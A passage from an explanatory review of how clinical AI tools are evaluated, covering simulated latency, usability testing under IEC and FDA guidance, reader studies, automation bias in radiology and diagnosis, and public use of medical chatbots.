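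All of these timings came from a simulation. For each of 100 trials, the program drew network delays at random from assumed ranges of 2 to 8 milliseconds between the device and the edge and 40 to 80 milliseconds between the edge and the cloud. It then added assumed computing times and a transfer time based on the message's size. The network ranges agree with published measurements of real connections, so the typical values are plausible. But because no delay drawn could exceed 80 milliseconds, the simulation could not produce a dropped connection, and its results are of little use for judging the worst 1% of messages.

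The simulated throughput figures are harder to trust. Mangala and colleagues report that the edge handled 186.5 requests per second with five users, but only 46.6 with 20 users sending larger messages. The first figure equals the number of users divided by the average delay. The same calculation for 20 users gives 466, ten times the published number, and the cloud's heavy-load figure differs by the same factor. The researchers may have made an adjustment they did not describe, or misplaced a decimal point, so the apparent 75% fall is not a reliable basis for planning a hospital's capacity.

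Sammangi, Jagatha and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized AI-driven IoT Architecture for Privacy-Preserving and Latency-Optimized Healthcare*, used physical equipment, with small computers at the edge and commercial cloud services. They report 40% lower latency than a conventional cloud system, although their abstract describes the improvement as "orders of magnitude". Their design also added a blockchain and changed how the models were trained, so the 40% reduction cannot be attributed solely to moving computation to the edge.

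Aziz and colleagues give a formula for working out where the computation should run. In words, it is:

latency = computing time on the device + (data sent ÷ upload speed) + network and queueing delays + computing time on the server

A 5-megabyte eye photograph takes 20 seconds to upload at 2 megabits per second and 2 seconds at 20 megabits per second. A clinic with a slow connection can therefore save much more time by running the model locally. Designers can also split a model, running its first layers on the device and sending the intermediate result to a server. This reduces the upload time only if the intermediate result is smaller than the original data.

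A local model is faster and less dependent on the network, and it can protect privacy because the raw recording need not leave the building. The cloud, however, can store years of data, and the maker can update one central model instead of thousands of devices. Locharoenrat also found that systems that spread the work over several nearby computers often had lower latency but used more energy.

Developers usually have to compress a model to fit it on a small device. They may store its numbers less precisely, remove connections that contribute little, or train a smaller model to imitate it. Compression can affect calibration as well as sensitivity, so developers need to repeat the accuracy tests on the compressed model, using the processor that will run it.

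Suppose compression lowers sensitivity from 95% to 93%. The tool would then miss 20 more people out of every 1,000 with the condition. In Mangala and colleagues' simulation, edge processing saved 108 milliseconds on an emergency message, about 0.01% of the clinical delay in the heart-patch example. That saving would not justify the extra missed cases unless the patient often loses the connection. One compromise is to run a small model on the device for emergencies and a larger one in the cloud for everything else, but then somebody has to decide what staff should do when the two models give different results.

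### Working back from the clinical deadline

A delay is acceptable if it leaves people enough time to act. To set a limit, a developer can start with the time by which the patient needs help and subtract the time staff need. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives a target of less than 90 minutes from hospital arrival to the start of a procedure to remove a clot from the brain. The other figures in this table are illustrative.

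| Situation | Deadline | Time needed for other steps | Left for the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous heart rhythm on a ward | Nurse at the bedside within 60 s | 40 s to notice the alert and reach the patient | 20 s |
| Stroke scan | Clot removal begins within 90 min of arrival | 80 min to scan, decide and prepare | 10 min |
| Eye screening | Result before the patient leaves, after 20 min | 12 min to take photographs and explain the result | 8 min |

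The heart patch described earlier would fail the first test because buffering alone takes up to 30 seconds, before any data is uploaded. The designer would have to shorten the buffer or detect the rhythm on the patch itself, and the alert would have to go out before the technician's ten-minute review. The patch might still be adequate for finding an occasional irregular rhythm that a doctor will discuss with the patient the following week.

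Diabetic eye disease usually develops slowly, so waiting until the next day for a result would rarely harm the patient's eyes. The eight-minute deadline exists because staff may struggle to contact patients who have gone home. It also has to allow for repeat photographs. AEYE-DS allowed six submissions, which would leave 80 seconds for each. Slow internet has made waiting for results a practical problem in Thai clinics.

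The limit should apply to nearly all results, with missing ones counted as late. For the ward, the requirement might be that 99% of alerts arrive within 20 seconds. Giving each step its own 95% target would be less strict than it sounds, because six steps that each met their target 95% of the time, independently of one another, would all meet them only 74% of the time. A quick step can sometimes make up for a slow one, but a test of the complete pipeline is needed to measure how often.

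### Stroke alerts and time to treatment

Stroke care provides some of the best evidence on whether faster results lead to faster treatment. In a large vessel occlusion, a clot blocks a major artery in the brain. Doctors can often remove the clot with a procedure called thrombectomy, which works better the sooner it happens.

In *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (2023), Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues tested alerts at four Houston-area hospitals. Scanners sent images to a cloud model, which notified the stroke team through a phone app. Transmission and analysis took less than five minutes on average. The researchers switched on the alerts one hospital at a time, in random order except that the main academic hospital went last. This helped them separate the effect of the alerts from gradual improvements in stroke care.

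Among 243 patients who had thrombectomy, the time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval, 4.2 to 18.2). The researchers found no difference in patients' ability to live independently after 90 days, but the trial was too small to rule one out. Deaths fell from 31% to 13% in an unadjusted comparison, and the researchers had no clear explanation for this.

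The trial does not show that the model alone accounted for the 11 minutes. The app also let the team view scans on their phones and message one another, and staff may have worked faster because colleagues could see how each case was progressing.

A Swedish study suggests that messaging is not essential. Karlsson, Cadeborn and colleagues (2026) followed 970 thrombectomy patients in a region that introduced a similar tool but did not use its messaging feature (*Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system*). After adjustment for differences between the patients, the median time from the first scan to the start of the procedure fell from 47 minutes in the year before the tool to 35 minutes in the second year after it. The time until doctors could see a map of blood flow in the brain fell only from seven minutes to six.

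Most of the 12-minute saving therefore did not come from producing the map faster. Karlsson and colleagues suggest that specialists made decisions sooner because they could open the images immediately, wherever in the region the patient was. The saving was concentrated in smaller hospitals that had to transfer patients for thrombectomy. The one-minute difference is also uncertain because, before the change, timing stopped when the map reached the hospital's image archive and, afterwards, when it reached the app. The study had no comparison region, so other changes in care could have contributed to either result. Patients' recovery did not measurably improve.

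Larger time savings often come from slower starting points or weaker comparisons. According to NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025), AI use was associated with patients leaving 64 minutes sooner from hospitals that could not perform thrombectomy. Karlsson and colleagues caution that staff in that evaluation did not use the software for every patient, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also cite an American study in which the time from arrival to thrombectomy fell by 86 minutes, but from a starting point of 207 minutes.

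The Houston and Swedish studies timed only patients who had thrombectomy, so they do not show how many suitable patients the software missed or how much time staff spent on false alerts.

Most technical tests stop even earlier, when the result reaches a screen. The simulated clinicians in the sepsis test requested scores but never had to notice a warning, interpret it or decide what to do. Even the Houston researchers, who counted the app's active users each week, could not tell from those counts whether a particular doctor had read an alert, understood it or changed a patient's treatment because of it.

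## Usability tests with simulated use

Most usability tests simulate the clinic, often with a manikin in place of the patient, so users' mistakes don't harm anyone. Researchers can therefore disconnect a monitor without warning, or give two patients similar names, and watch how users respond.

These tests look for mistakes called use errors. *Medical devices* (IEC, 2015), the international standard usually known as IEC 62366-1, defines a use error as something a user does or fails to do that leads to a result the maker did not intend or the user did not expect. A dropped connection is a malfunction rather than a use error, but a nurse who keeps trusting the screen after the connection drops has made a use error, even without realising it.

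### The current standard and guidance

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the current edition of the standard, *Medical devices*, in 2020. It combines the 2015 text with an amendment that addressed 22 issues but did not fundamentally change the process. Germany's standards institute, DIN, lists work on guidance for devices that use AI on its project page, also titled *Medical devices*. That work began on August 3, 2026.

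The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) describes a similar process for the American market. The FDA revised the guidance on August 3, 2026. According to Research Collective, a human-factors firm, the revision updated the definitions and removed an outline for reports but left the process largely unchanged.

A separate FDA document covers how much of this work a company should include when it applies to sell a device. The FDA issued a draft in December 2022, made it final on May 29, 2026 and began applying it on August 1. In *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, Lenz (2026) writes that it had not always been clear which types of device needed usability testing in the application.

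In *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, FDA staff members Fiala and Maiorana (2026) explain the three levels of detail for these submissions. A company may need to send a short summary, a reasoned case for leaving out test results, or a full report with the results of the final usability test. The level determines what the company sends but not how it should test the device.

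One of their examples is software that detects lesions in the gut. If the company improves the detection algorithm without changing the screens, users, setting, training or labelling, a short statement is enough. This is reasonable for many updates, but an algorithm that raises more alerts can change how people work even if the screens stay the same. The company should check for this before concluding that an update does not affect use.

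### Finding the critical tasks

Suppose a company makes a heart patch that sends recordings to the cloud and shows the results on a tablet at the nurses' station. Under the IEC standard, the company first writes down the device's medical purpose, the intended patients, the part of the body involved, the users, the setting and how the device works. The users include ward nurses who look after several patients at once, sometimes at night and with other alarms sounding. If patients or technicians also handle the patch, the company describes them separately, because they do different tasks and know different things.

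The company then lists every task, the ways someone could get it wrong and the harm that could follow. It can find likely errors in complaint files and public incident databases, and by watching nurses use the monitors they already have. The FDA calls a task critical if doing it wrongly, or not doing it, could cause serious harm, which includes compromised medical care. For the heart monitor, part of the list might look like this:

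| Task | Possible use error | Possible harm | Critical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair the patch with the patient's record | The nurse selects the patient in the next bed | Staff treat the wrong patient and miss the one who is ill | Yes |
| Notice a lost connection | The nurse takes the last trace received for a live one | Nobody sees a dangerous rhythm | Yes |
| Respond to a "no result" screen | The nurse takes it to mean that nothing is wrong and does not repeat the recording | Treatment starts late | Yes |
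| Tell "normal" from "not analysed" | The nurse reads an empty alert list as a normal result | Treatment starts late | Yes |
| Print last week's summary | The nurse prints the wrong week and has to print again | A few minutes' delay | No |

The last column does not depend on how likely each error is. Engineers normally judge a risk by both its probability and its severity, but the FDA points out that the probability of a use error is very hard to determine. Designers discover many use errors only when they watch somebody use the device.

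The third and fourth tasks would not come up in an accuracy study that left out unreadable recordings. On a ward, the software may have analysed a recording and found nothing abnormal, tried to analyse it and failed, or not started. If the tablet marks only abnormal results, all three cases look the same to the nurse.

Once the company knows the hazards, it should first try to remove them by changing the design. For example, it could replace the list of patients with a wristband scan, so the nurse can't pick the wrong name from the list. If that isn't possible, it can build in a safeguard, such as a warning when two patients on the ward have similar names. Written instructions and training come last, because instructions may not be at hand and people forget what they learned.

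The FDA counts foreseeable bad habits among the hazards of use. If busy nurses are likely to pair several patches at the desk before walking to the beds, for example, the company should design for that. The IEC process does not cover reckless use or sabotage that no reasonable design could prevent.

### Formative tests and the final design

Formative tests take place while the design can still change. They can be informal, with a few participants and a paper mock-up, and the researcher can interrupt to ask what a participant is thinking.

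For example, a researcher might show five nurses a drawing of the tablet's patient list, in which a grey dash means "not analysed". Three think the dash means "no problems", and one of them explains that it meant "no alarms" on the ward's old monitor. The designers replace it with the words "Not analysed since 14:10" and test the new version with other nurses. The nurse's explanation is more useful here than the count of three out of five, because the designers can use it to decide what to change.

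Company employees can take part in formative tests, although the FDA warns that they may know the device too well or hesitate to criticise it. Formative tests can also reveal critical tasks that the company had not identified. If a nurse silences a "connection lost" warning and then forgets about it, the company should add handling that warning to its list of critical tasks.

### The summative test

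When the design is final, the company runs a summative test, which the FDA calls human factors validation testing. People who represent the intended users perform all the critical tasks with the finished product and its final instructions. They get the same training as real users, then wait at least an hour, and sometimes days, because people forget some of their training before they use a device. Participants may consult the instructions, but the researcher does not tell them to. The researcher also does not ask them to think aloud, because people do not work that way in practice.

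A session for the heart monitor could use a mock ward with two manikins named Maria Santos and Mario Santos. The nurse fits and pairs both patches, then starts an unrelated job, such as preparing medicines. While the nurse is busy, the researcher cuts one patch's connection without announcing it, because asking the nurse to watch for a lost connection would make the task too easy.

Later, the tablet shows "normal" for one patient and "not analysed" for the other, and the nurse has to brief a colleague on the next shift. If the nurse says both results were normal, the researcher has learned, without asking a leading question, that the nurse misread "not analysed".

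The company has to decide before the test what counts as success. For pairing, this might mean linking both patches to the correct records without help. The FDA advises timing a task only if its speed matters clinically. Speed matters when the connection is lost, because the patient isn't monitored until somebody notices, but it probably doesn't matter for pairing.

Afterwards, the researcher interviews the nurse about each error and difficulty. If the test reveals errors that could cause serious harm and that a better design could prevent, the company should change the design and test it again, which in effect makes the first test another formative one. If the company proposes clearer instructions or more training, the FDA wants data showing that they reduce the risk.

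Even a well-run session differs from a real shift. Nurses know they are being watched and probably expect something to go wrong. An hour in a mock ward also cannot show whether they will still respond to a "connection lost" warning after patients walking to the bathroom have triggered it 50 times.

### What 15 participants can show

The FDA's 2016 guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If nurses, technicians and patients all use the heart monitor, the recommended minimum is 45 people.

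If a proportion p of users would make a certain error, the chance of seeing it at least once among n participants is:

chance of seeing the error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one nurse in ten makes a particular error, the chance that all 15 nurses in the test avoid it is 0.9^15, or 21%, so the test has a 79% chance of revealing the error.

| Share of users who make the error | Seen with 5 participants | Seen with 8 | Seen with 15 |
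|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 76% | 90% | 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 57% | 79% |
| 5% | 23% | 34% | 54% |
| 1% | 5% | 8% | 14% |

Outsourced Pharma (2019) reports that the IEC's companion guidance suggests five to eight participants for formative tests, based on this kind of calculation. A small group will probably reveal the common problems, which the designers can fix before recruiting the next group.

If none of the 15 nurses pairs the patch with the wrong patient, that is only weak evidence that the error is rare. Even if 18% of all nurses would make the error, there would be a 5% chance that none of the 15 did. The 95% upper confidence bound on the true error rate is therefore about 18%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the company would need to test about 299 nurses and observe no such errors.

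At an error rate of 1%, a hospital that fits 200 patches a month would connect about two of them to the wrong record every month, yet a test in which 15 nurses each paired one patch would have an 86% chance of missing the problem. Asking each nurse to pair 20 patches would produce 300 attempts, but from the same 15 people, who would get better with practice. The calculation assumes that the participants are typical of the nurses who will use the device and behave as they would at work.

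The test is still useful because its main purpose is to find the causes of errors, and one error can be enough to reveal a cause. Suppose one of 15 nurses chooses the wrong patient. The true error rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 32%, so the test is almost no use for estimating how often this will happen. But the nurse explains that the tablet cut off both patients' names after "Mari", and the designers can see that this would confuse other people too and fix it without knowing the error rate.

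Simulation is also an efficient way to study rare events. If each nurse loses the connection about once a month, an observer on the ward could wait weeks to see a few cases. In a simulated test, all 15 nurses experience a lost connection in the same week, and the researchers know exactly when each one began.

A company that finds no errors in a usability test should report that it looked for serious problems and found none, rather than claim a 100% success rate. Estimating the success rate requires many more users, preferably observed at work.

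### Questionnaires about usability and workload

Researchers often ask participants to rate a device after using it. The System Usability Scale (SUS) has ten statements, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Half are favourable and half are unfavourable. The researcher subtracts 1 from each favourable rating, subtracts each unfavourable rating from 5, adds up the ten results and multiplies the total by 2.5 to get a score from 0 to 100. Somebody who gives every favourable statement a 4 and every unfavourable one a 2 therefore has a score of 75, which does not mean that they completed 75% of the tasks.

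The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures how demanding a task felt. Participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. These ratings can reveal problems that error counts miss. For example, a nurse may make no errors in a quiet test room but have to work so hard that mistakes are likely on a busy ward.

Neither questionnaire measures safety. A nurse who pairs the patch with the wrong patient and never notices may still rate the process as quick and pleasant. The FDA therefore wants researchers to observe whether participants complete critical tasks rather than rely only on their opinions.

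Satisfaction and safety can also conflict. Scanning a wristband takes longer than tapping a name, so a safer version of the monitor might get a lower SUS score. A high average can also hide a serious problem. If 14 nurses give the monitor a score of 90 and one gives it 30, the average is 86, although the nurse who gave it 30 may have found a dangerous fault.

### An AI copilot in nephrology and obstetrics

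*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of AICare that used both questionnaires. AICare is a program that uses health records to estimate the risk of death within a year for people with kidney failure, and the risk of premature birth for women expecting more than one baby. A chart shows how the risk has changed from visit to visit, a list shows which measurements influenced it most, and an online language model writes a summary with advice.

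Zhu and colleagues tested AICare with 11 physicians, two nurses, two medical students and an intern. Only three of the 16 participants worked in obstetrics. Each reviewed ten past cases from their own specialty in a quiet office, five with AICare and five with a static summary of the same patient data. Nine participants used AICare first and seven used it second, which helps separate the program's effect from those of practice and tiredness. The researchers deliberately included some cases that the model had got wrong.

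Participants reported a lower workload with AICare (p = .023) and more confidence in their assessments (p = .018). Total task time did not differ significantly, although senior clinicians took slightly longer with AICare. They examined the underlying data more actively and used it to challenge the program's reasoning, while junior clinicians used the program more to guide how they organised their own analysis.

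Accuracy was similar with and without AICare, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that the program reduced workload without compromising accuracy. The study was too small to show that accuracy was not compromised. Sixteen people assessed five cases each in each condition, giving 80 assessments with AICare and 80 without. Even if all of these were independent, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy would be roughly 15 percentage points. AICare could have raised or lowered accuracy by ten points without the study detecting it.

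The gain in confidence is therefore difficult to interpret. Confidence is useful if it rises when people are right, but if they become more confident about every case without becoming more accurate, they will also be more confident in their mistakes. Testing whether junior staff are more likely to follow the program when it is wrong would require an experiment that compares the answers they give after correct advice and after incorrect advice.

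It is also unclear how much of the lower workload came from the AI. The static summary used for comparison had neither predictions nor interactive charts, so some of the benefit may have come from seeing a patient's test results plotted over time. A third condition with the charts but no predictions would have helped separate the effect of the charts from that of the predictions. Participants rated only AICare on the SUS, so their scores cannot show whether they found it easier to use than the static summary.

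The study is most informative about how people with different levels of experience use the same screen. It was not a summative test, and participants assessed risk without having to handle failures. A summative test would also need to check what clinicians do if the online language model does not respond or its summary contradicts the chart.

### Usability figures without real users

*IyáCare* (Ankeli and Ogore, 2025) reports usability figures that sound more definite, with "92% task completion" within a limit of three clicks and 89% satisfaction. The figures are for the interface of a maternal-care prototype for sub-Saharan Africa that combines sensor readings, a model that predicts high-risk pregnancies, and shared health records.

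The 92% comes from simulated usability testing, and the 89% from experts who stood in for healthcare providers. Ankeli and Ogore do not say how many people took part or which tasks they tried. They acknowledge that community health workers, nurses and physicians in the region still need to test the system. The experts may have spotted real problems with the design, but their satisfaction cannot show that a health worker with a weak phone signal and a waiting patient would be satisfied.

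Simulated use is normal in usability testing, and the heart-monitor test also relied on it, with real nurses and simulated patients. For IyáCare, experts also stood in for the health workers, whose mistakes a usability test is supposed to reveal.

A three-click limit is also a poor substitute for a list of critical tasks. A health worker can open the wrong patient's record in three clicks, and a fourth click to confirm the name might prevent the error. Readers also cannot tell from the 92% figure which tasks made up the other 8%. They hardly matter if they involved changing a password, but the interface is not ready for use if they involved opening an emergency alert.

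## Experiments on clinicians and patients using AI advice

A clinician can complete every task in a usability test and still make the wrong diagnosis because the AI's advice was wrong. Researchers use reader studies to measure how advice changes people's answers. Several clinicians judge the same cases with and without the tool, and researchers score their answers against a reference standard.

### How a reader study works

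Liu, Chen and colleagues used this design to test Cerebra in *A Multidisciplinary AI Board for Multimodal Dementia Characterization and Risk Assessment* (2026). The program combines health records, doctors' notes and scans to estimate a patient's risk of a dementia diagnosis within three years, and shows the estimate and the evidence for it on a dashboard. Six clinicians each reviewed 40 past cases, half of them high-risk, judging 20 with the dashboard and 20 from the raw data alone.

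The study was a randomised crossover, so every clinician worked under both conditions. As in the AICare study, the order varied to limit the effect of practice. When readers see the same case twice, researchers also leave several weeks between sessions so that readers forget their first answers.

| Measure | Without Cerebra | With Cerebra |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 58.0% | 87.8% |
| Specificity | 73.5% | 78.7% |
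| Accuracy | 65.8% | 83.3% |

The 17.5-point gain in accuracy would be smaller in a clinic. In the health records that Liu and colleagues used to test the program, only about 5% of patients went on to a dementia diagnosis. At that prevalence, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a gain of about six points, because most of the improvement was in recognising high-risk patients, who would be rare. The positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who go on to a diagnosis, would rise from about 10% to only 18%.

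The clinicians also did better with Cerebra than it would probably have done alone. Its AUC for three-year risk was 0.80 at the main hospital, and a model with that AUC and a specificity of 79% would typically have a sensitivity of about 65%. The clinicians may have added knowledge of their own, or the 40 cases may have been easier than average. Cerebra's score on those cases without the clinicians would help distinguish these explanations.

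A reader study mainly compares people using the tool with people working without it. Comparing the tool with clinicians instead tests whether it could replace them. The two comparisons can give different results, as *AI Consilium* (2026) shows in a summary of three randomised trials of doctors using language models. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the second, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In the third, from 2026, doctors made better diagnoses with AI, whether it gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either of the last two trials.

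### Joint sensitivity

A formula for the sensitivity of the reader and tool together helps to explain these results. If s is the tool's sensitivity and P(A | B) means the probability of A given B, then:

joint sensitivity = s × P(reader says yes | tool flags a true case) + (1 − s) × P(reader says yes | tool misses it)

The following figures are illustrative, for a tool with a sensitivity of 90%.

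| True cases | Reader alone | Reader with tool, still checking | Reader with tool, trusting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the tool (90%) | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Missed by the tool (10%) | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| All | 85% | 89.5% | 86.5% |

Both readers who use the tool do worse than its 90%, because they overrule some of its correct alerts and catch too few of the cases it misses to make up for this. The trusting reader does better than the reader alone. A study that reported only the totals would show this 1.5-point improvement, but not that readers catch only one in ten of the cases the tool misses, down from four in ten without it.

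Specificity needs the same calculation, using healthy people:

joint specificity = t × P(reader says no | tool clears a healthy person) + (1 − t) × P(reader says no | tool flags a healthy person)

Here t is the tool's specificity. If t is 0.90 and the two probabilities are 0.98 and 0.60, joint specificity is 94.2%. If readers become less willing to dismiss false alerts and the second probability falls to 0.30, joint specificity falls to 91.2%. At a prevalence of 1%, this raises the number of false positives per 1,000 people tested from about 57 to about 87.

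### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, or to miss what it does not flag. In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured it without using a real AI. They told 27 radiologists that suggested ratings for 50 mammograms came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

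| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists never read mammograms without AI suggestions, a limitation that the radiology news site Diagnostic Imaging also reports. The gap of up to 60 points therefore combines the harm from wrong advice with any help from correct advice.

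In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the English breast screening programme judged 60 mammograms unaided, then judged them again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. If a tool caught 90% of cancers, the same fall on the other 10% would lower readers' overall sensitivity by 3.2 points. To offset this, their sensitivity on the cancers the tool caught would have to rise by at least 3.6 points.

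However, specificity rose from 21% to 39% on healthy women whom the AI wrongly flagged. It would have fallen if readers had just followed the AI. All the readers used the AI in the second round, so they may have become more reluctant by then to call women back for tests, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Their sensitivity on the 26 cancers that the AI flagged would help to test this. Eye-tracking gives some evidence of automation bias, since readers fixed their gaze less often on cancers the AI had missed, but the difference was small (0.44 against 0.47 times per second).

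False alerts misled some readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans twice for bulges in the arteries. When the AI marked a bulge that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%.

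*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested a model with a consistent bias in a larger experiment. 457 clinicians from 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, with their X-rays and laboratory results, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible. The researchers asked each clinician to assess two patients without AI, then six with it. Three of the six predictions came from an ordinary model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

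Accuracy was 73.0% without AI, 2.9 points higher with the ordinary model, and 11.3 points lower with the biased one. On these figures, the ordinary model's benefit would disappear if about one prediction in five had this kind of bias. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected both comparisons with that baseline. They are less likely to explain the 14-point gap between the two models.

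Clinicians also make some of the same mistakes as an AI without seeing its advice, because some cases are hard for both. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* is one of the few experiments to measure this. When the AI was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where they could see its suggestion, and in 19 of 47 (40%) where it ran in the background, hidden from them. The difference was not statistically significant. Even if it is real, most of the matching errors would probably have happened anyway, so the share of wrong advice that people appear to follow can greatly overstate automation bias.

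Doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically still did worse when the AI's advice contained errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered critical evaluation. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult or ignore advice from GPT-4o. About 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors whose advice was free of errors scored 84.9%, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points over all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

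The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors would have done better without it. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one would make fewer mistakes. But the researchers wrote these errors themselves, so the result depends less on the model's ability than on how doctors respond to a plausible mistake.

Overall harm depends on how often the tool is wrong and on how people respond. In a crossover trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Pathologists adopted a wrong answer to the patient's detriment in 12 readings, or 0.2% of the total.

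### Whether explanations help

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether seeing the reasons for a tool's answer helps clinicians notice when those reasons are bad. They gave half the clinicians heatmaps, which mark the parts of the X-ray that influenced the model most. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians who saw these heatmaps still scored 9.1 points below the baseline. The estimated benefit of adding heatmaps to the biased model's advice was 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped moderately or not at all.

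*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes another experiment, in which explanations added little. The accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a more favourable result from Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When radiologists saw a changed rating before forming their own opinion, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without a heatmap and 17.8% with one.

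However, the radiologists had already read every mammogram twice before the heatmap session. The heatmaps may also have been unusually helpful. If the researchers changed only the rating, the heatmap was still based on the model's original rating, and radiologists could have noticed the mismatch. When a model makes a mistake on its own, its heatmap may match the wrong rating.

Citations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 dermatology physicians used CORA, a program built on the language model Llama-4 Scout that answers questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They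 corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 correct ones.

In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians who thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one citation supported it kept theirs in 8 of 23. This does not prove that the citations changed their minds, since physicians already persuaded by CORA's answer might have judged its citations more generously. A stronger test would randomly assign convincing or irrelevant citations to the same wrong answer.

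### Members of the public using chatbots

Patients have to decide what to tell an AI as well as whether to believe it. A team led by the University of Oxford studied this with 1,298 people in Britain and ten medical scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Participants had to identify what might be wrong and choose what to do, such as calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while others used whatever they normally would, such as an internet search. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) gives the results:

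| | Relevant condition identified | Correct course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a chatbot | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than those without one. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes what went wrong: users often didn't know what information to provide, small changes in wording could produce very different answers, and the chatbots mixed good and bad advice, which users struggled to tell apart. In one example, two people described the symptoms of the same dangerous bleed. The one who wrote of the "worst headache ever" was told to go to hospital, while the one who wrote of a "terrible" headache was told to lie down in a dark room.

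All three chatbots are now old, but more medical knowledge alone would not close most of the gap in identifying conditions, because they already identified almost all of them when given the full scenario. A newer chatbot might do better by asking about symptoms the user left out. Researchers would need to test that with people, because typing in a complete scenario skips the step where users describe their own symptoms, which caused much of the trouble. Better models could improve the advice on what to do more directly, since the chatbots alone gave the right advice in only 56% of cases.

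The participants acted out a scenario that doctors had written. A real patient can say how a headache feels and when it began, but may be frightened or in too much pain to type a careful description. The study therefore cannot show how often chatbot users with real symptoms make the wrong decision.

### What a "human in the loop" needs

Makers often describe human review, or a "human in the loop", as a safeguard against AI errors, and some laws require human oversight. A person can only catch an error under certain conditions, however:

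| The reader needs | Example of a reader who lacks it |
|---|---|
| Time | A technician has 59 alerts to check before the end of a shift |
| Independent information | A doctor sees a patient's risk score but not the heart recording |
| Skill | A nurse has never learned to recognise disease in eye photographs |
| Authority to overrule | A clinic assistant suspects disease but can refer only patients with a positive result |

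These conditions are necessary but do not guarantee that the reader will catch the error. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had the X-rays and laboratory results, but wrong advice still lowered both groups' scores. Skill has helped in several experiments, but the very experienced radiologists in the 2023 mammography study still rated fewer than half the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

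One proposed remedy is to have radiologists form an opinion before they see the AI's. Pesapane and colleagues recommend this, but their own results give it little support. Without heatmaps, radiologists who had already judged a case correctly switched to the AI's wrong rating in 33.9% of cases, close to the 36.1% of cases in which they followed a wrong rating they saw first. The study had only six radiologists, so it could have missed a useful difference.

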